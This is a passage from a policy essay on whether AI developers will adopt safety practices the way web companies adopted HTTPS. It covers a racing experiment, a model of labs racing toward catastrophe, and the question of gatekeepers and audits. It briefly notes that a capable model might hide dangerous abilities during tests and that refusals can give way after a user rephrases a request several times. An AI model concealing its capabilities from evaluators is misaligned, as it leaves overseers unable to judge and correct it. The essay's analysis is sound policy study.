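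Even the tests are immature. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November arguing that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

Security tools also had to be invented before companies could adopt them. Open Whisper Systems spent three years on its protocol before WhatsApp used it, and Google had to develop Certificate Transparency because audits had failed to protect users. Missing science is a good excuse for weak risk analysis, where a company that copied every rival's best practice would still score only 39 percent, about half of what it would score on governance. But AI developers could adopt many useful practices without waiting for research, such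 as defining the role of an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic's framework describes that role in detail, and the median score on that criterion is zero.

### Delay may cost a company its lead

Google could encrypt Gmail with HTTPS without losing users to Yahoo, but companies backed out of practices that threatened revenue, such as Do Not Track and the removal of third-party cookies. Delaying a model's release for more safety work is more like those cases than like HTTPS, because a rival may release its own model in the meantime.

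Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this problem into an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing one rival. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

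Only players who won or tied risked losing all their points from the race because of unsafe choices. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows what two players could expect from a nine-round race under these rules, and how often people chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

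| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always safe | Expected points each, both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, both players would have done far better by staying safe, yet they chose the unsafe option more than half the time. The unsafe option was tempting because, against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round in nine wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of losing it even at the highest maximum risk.

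Fernández Domingos and Han set out to test whether people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and whether a person's general taste for risk predicted their choices. The data supported neither idea. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high when the opponent had just made one.

They also found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. After a round in which both had played safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a quarter. But this result was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048), and a simpler version showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that the opponent's last move influenced players is stronger than the evidence that falling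 behind did.

The players were not executives, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone else, while an AI accident could harm millions of outsiders. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would choose without competition. But it suggests that a developer may cut corners because a competitor has just done so, even if its managers dislike risk.

### A model of racing laboratories

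In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much safety work could achieve while companies keep racing. His model has three laboratories, each dividing its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. They start when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, but a laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

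In the baseline, each laboratory spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and 50 percent on making models more capable. The race then takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard, the model's running sum of danger, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount on later profits, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. Under a common rule, the threshold is r, or 0.0025, because no laboratory gains or loses a lead when all of them slow down together. A racing laboratory therefore turns down many delays that would benefit all three.

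Gan then requires every laboratory to spend more on safety.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capabilities by racing laboratories | Catastrophe risk when racing | Catastrophe risk with a common pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk by less than a third, because the laboratories also race harder. If one laboratory slows to the common pace, that does not help much either. Its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

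The contrast between 53.6 and 4.1 percent depends on strong assumptions. In the baseline, the common pace means spending 0.06 percent of computing power on capabilities and taking 69 months, which is close to stopping. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent even with the best pace. Serving customers earns nothing in the model, so the laboratories in the last row of the table serve none and race with all the computing power left after safety. Real companies need revenue from customers, so the model probably exaggerates how far they would offset extra safety work.

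Gan also took the 75 percent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. If he starts from 25 percent, the common pace lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The gap between racing and the common pace is then much smaller, but racing is still more dangerous. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who would make any common rule harder to agree on.

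The best reply is that a rule binding everyone removes most of the competitive disadvantage. Certificate issuers accepted shorter certificate lifetimes once they all faced the same deadline. Some safety practices, such as publishing a framework or accepting flaw reports, also cause little delay. But the White House Accord does not limit the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

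### Who could act as the gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper for AI would need to control something that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, as browser makers control access to users.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | Why it might not act, or might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing power | Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models themselves, and a refused customer could go to a competitor |
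| Chip makers | New chips | They profit from selling to every developer and see little of how buyers use the chips |
| Large customers | Contracts | They can judge a product more easily than the tests behind it, and the worst harm may fall on others |
| States | Access to their markets, and money through fines | Their laws are weaker against developers elsewhere |

Apple could shorten certificate lifetimes by itself, but a cloud provider that cut off a careless AI developer by itself would lose business. Several providers acting together could do more, but they might face an antitrust case. Google and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which commits companies to control their own models but includes no commitment to cut off careless developers.

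States are the strongest candidates because they can punish companies without losing them as customers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The federal government has been gentler. President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government examines advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The AI Responsibility Accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors.

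Voluntary deadlines may achieve something without a gatekeeper. On 3 December the Accord's six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Seoul deadline brought results, but some signatories ignored it, whereas browser makers' deadlines got even reluctant firms to act.

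### There may be less time to learn

The internet survived its security crises, and companies usually had years to respond. About a decade passed between Gmail making HTTPS the default and nearly all page loads using it. The Heartbleed and Log4Shell vulnerabilities were more than seven years apart.

Stelling and colleagues give reasons why AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as aviation did. Some harms could be irreversible, models may gain dangerous abilities before safeguards exist, and a capable model might hide those abilities during tests. There could also be little time. Gan assumes in the baseline that the second half of the progress takes about three months and carries three quarters of the danger. Under those assumptions, a practice that took ten years to spread would come too late to help.

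The Hugging Face intrusion is the best evidence that the comparison holds. It was serious but survivable, and about four months later OpenAI had signed agreements with outside evaluators. Few security practices were adopted that fast, although the fund set up after Heartbleed came sooner. But small failures help only if they resemble the large ones and developers recognise them in time.

### Adoption is not the same as safety

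If 95 percent of page loads use HTTPS, then 95 percent are encrypted, but twelve AI companies could all have safety frameworks without all being safe. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care against a federal register of emissions, but AI has no comparable register. Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret because a company that looks harder will find more of them. Catastrophes are a worse measure because the aim is for none to happen.

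Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. An evaluator with enough access can test the claim "our monitoring covers every internal use of this model," but not "we take safety seriously." Testing specific claims would measure more than counting frameworks does. The approach still depends on developers choosing claims that matter, and Apollo Research warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

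### Where the comparison holds, or favours AI

A few AI developers should be easier to persuade than hundreds of thousands of site owners. With fewer developers, there may also be less racing. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. But a single holdout matters more in AI than it did on the web, where an unencrypted site mostly endangered its own visitors.

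People also carry practices between AI companies, just as former Google employees brought the idea of transparency reports to Twitter. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can compare what each allows. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on fees from the companies it examines.

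The rules for reporting software flaws need little change for AI companies, because they run ordinary software too. OpenAI and Anthropic already follow such rules when they find flaws in others' software. A fixed deadline works less well for harmful model behaviour, because the developer may have to retrain the model and even then may not remove the behaviour completely.

Sharing data about incidents is another promising practice, because companies can learn from each other's near misses and lose much less ground by sharing them than by delaying a model. In July 2026, METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer and the access investigators might need. Certificate Transparency's public logs are a precedent, but browsers force certificate issuers to use them. An AI company can more easily keep an incident quiet, and it has more reason to if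 a state may cite the incident in a lawsuit.
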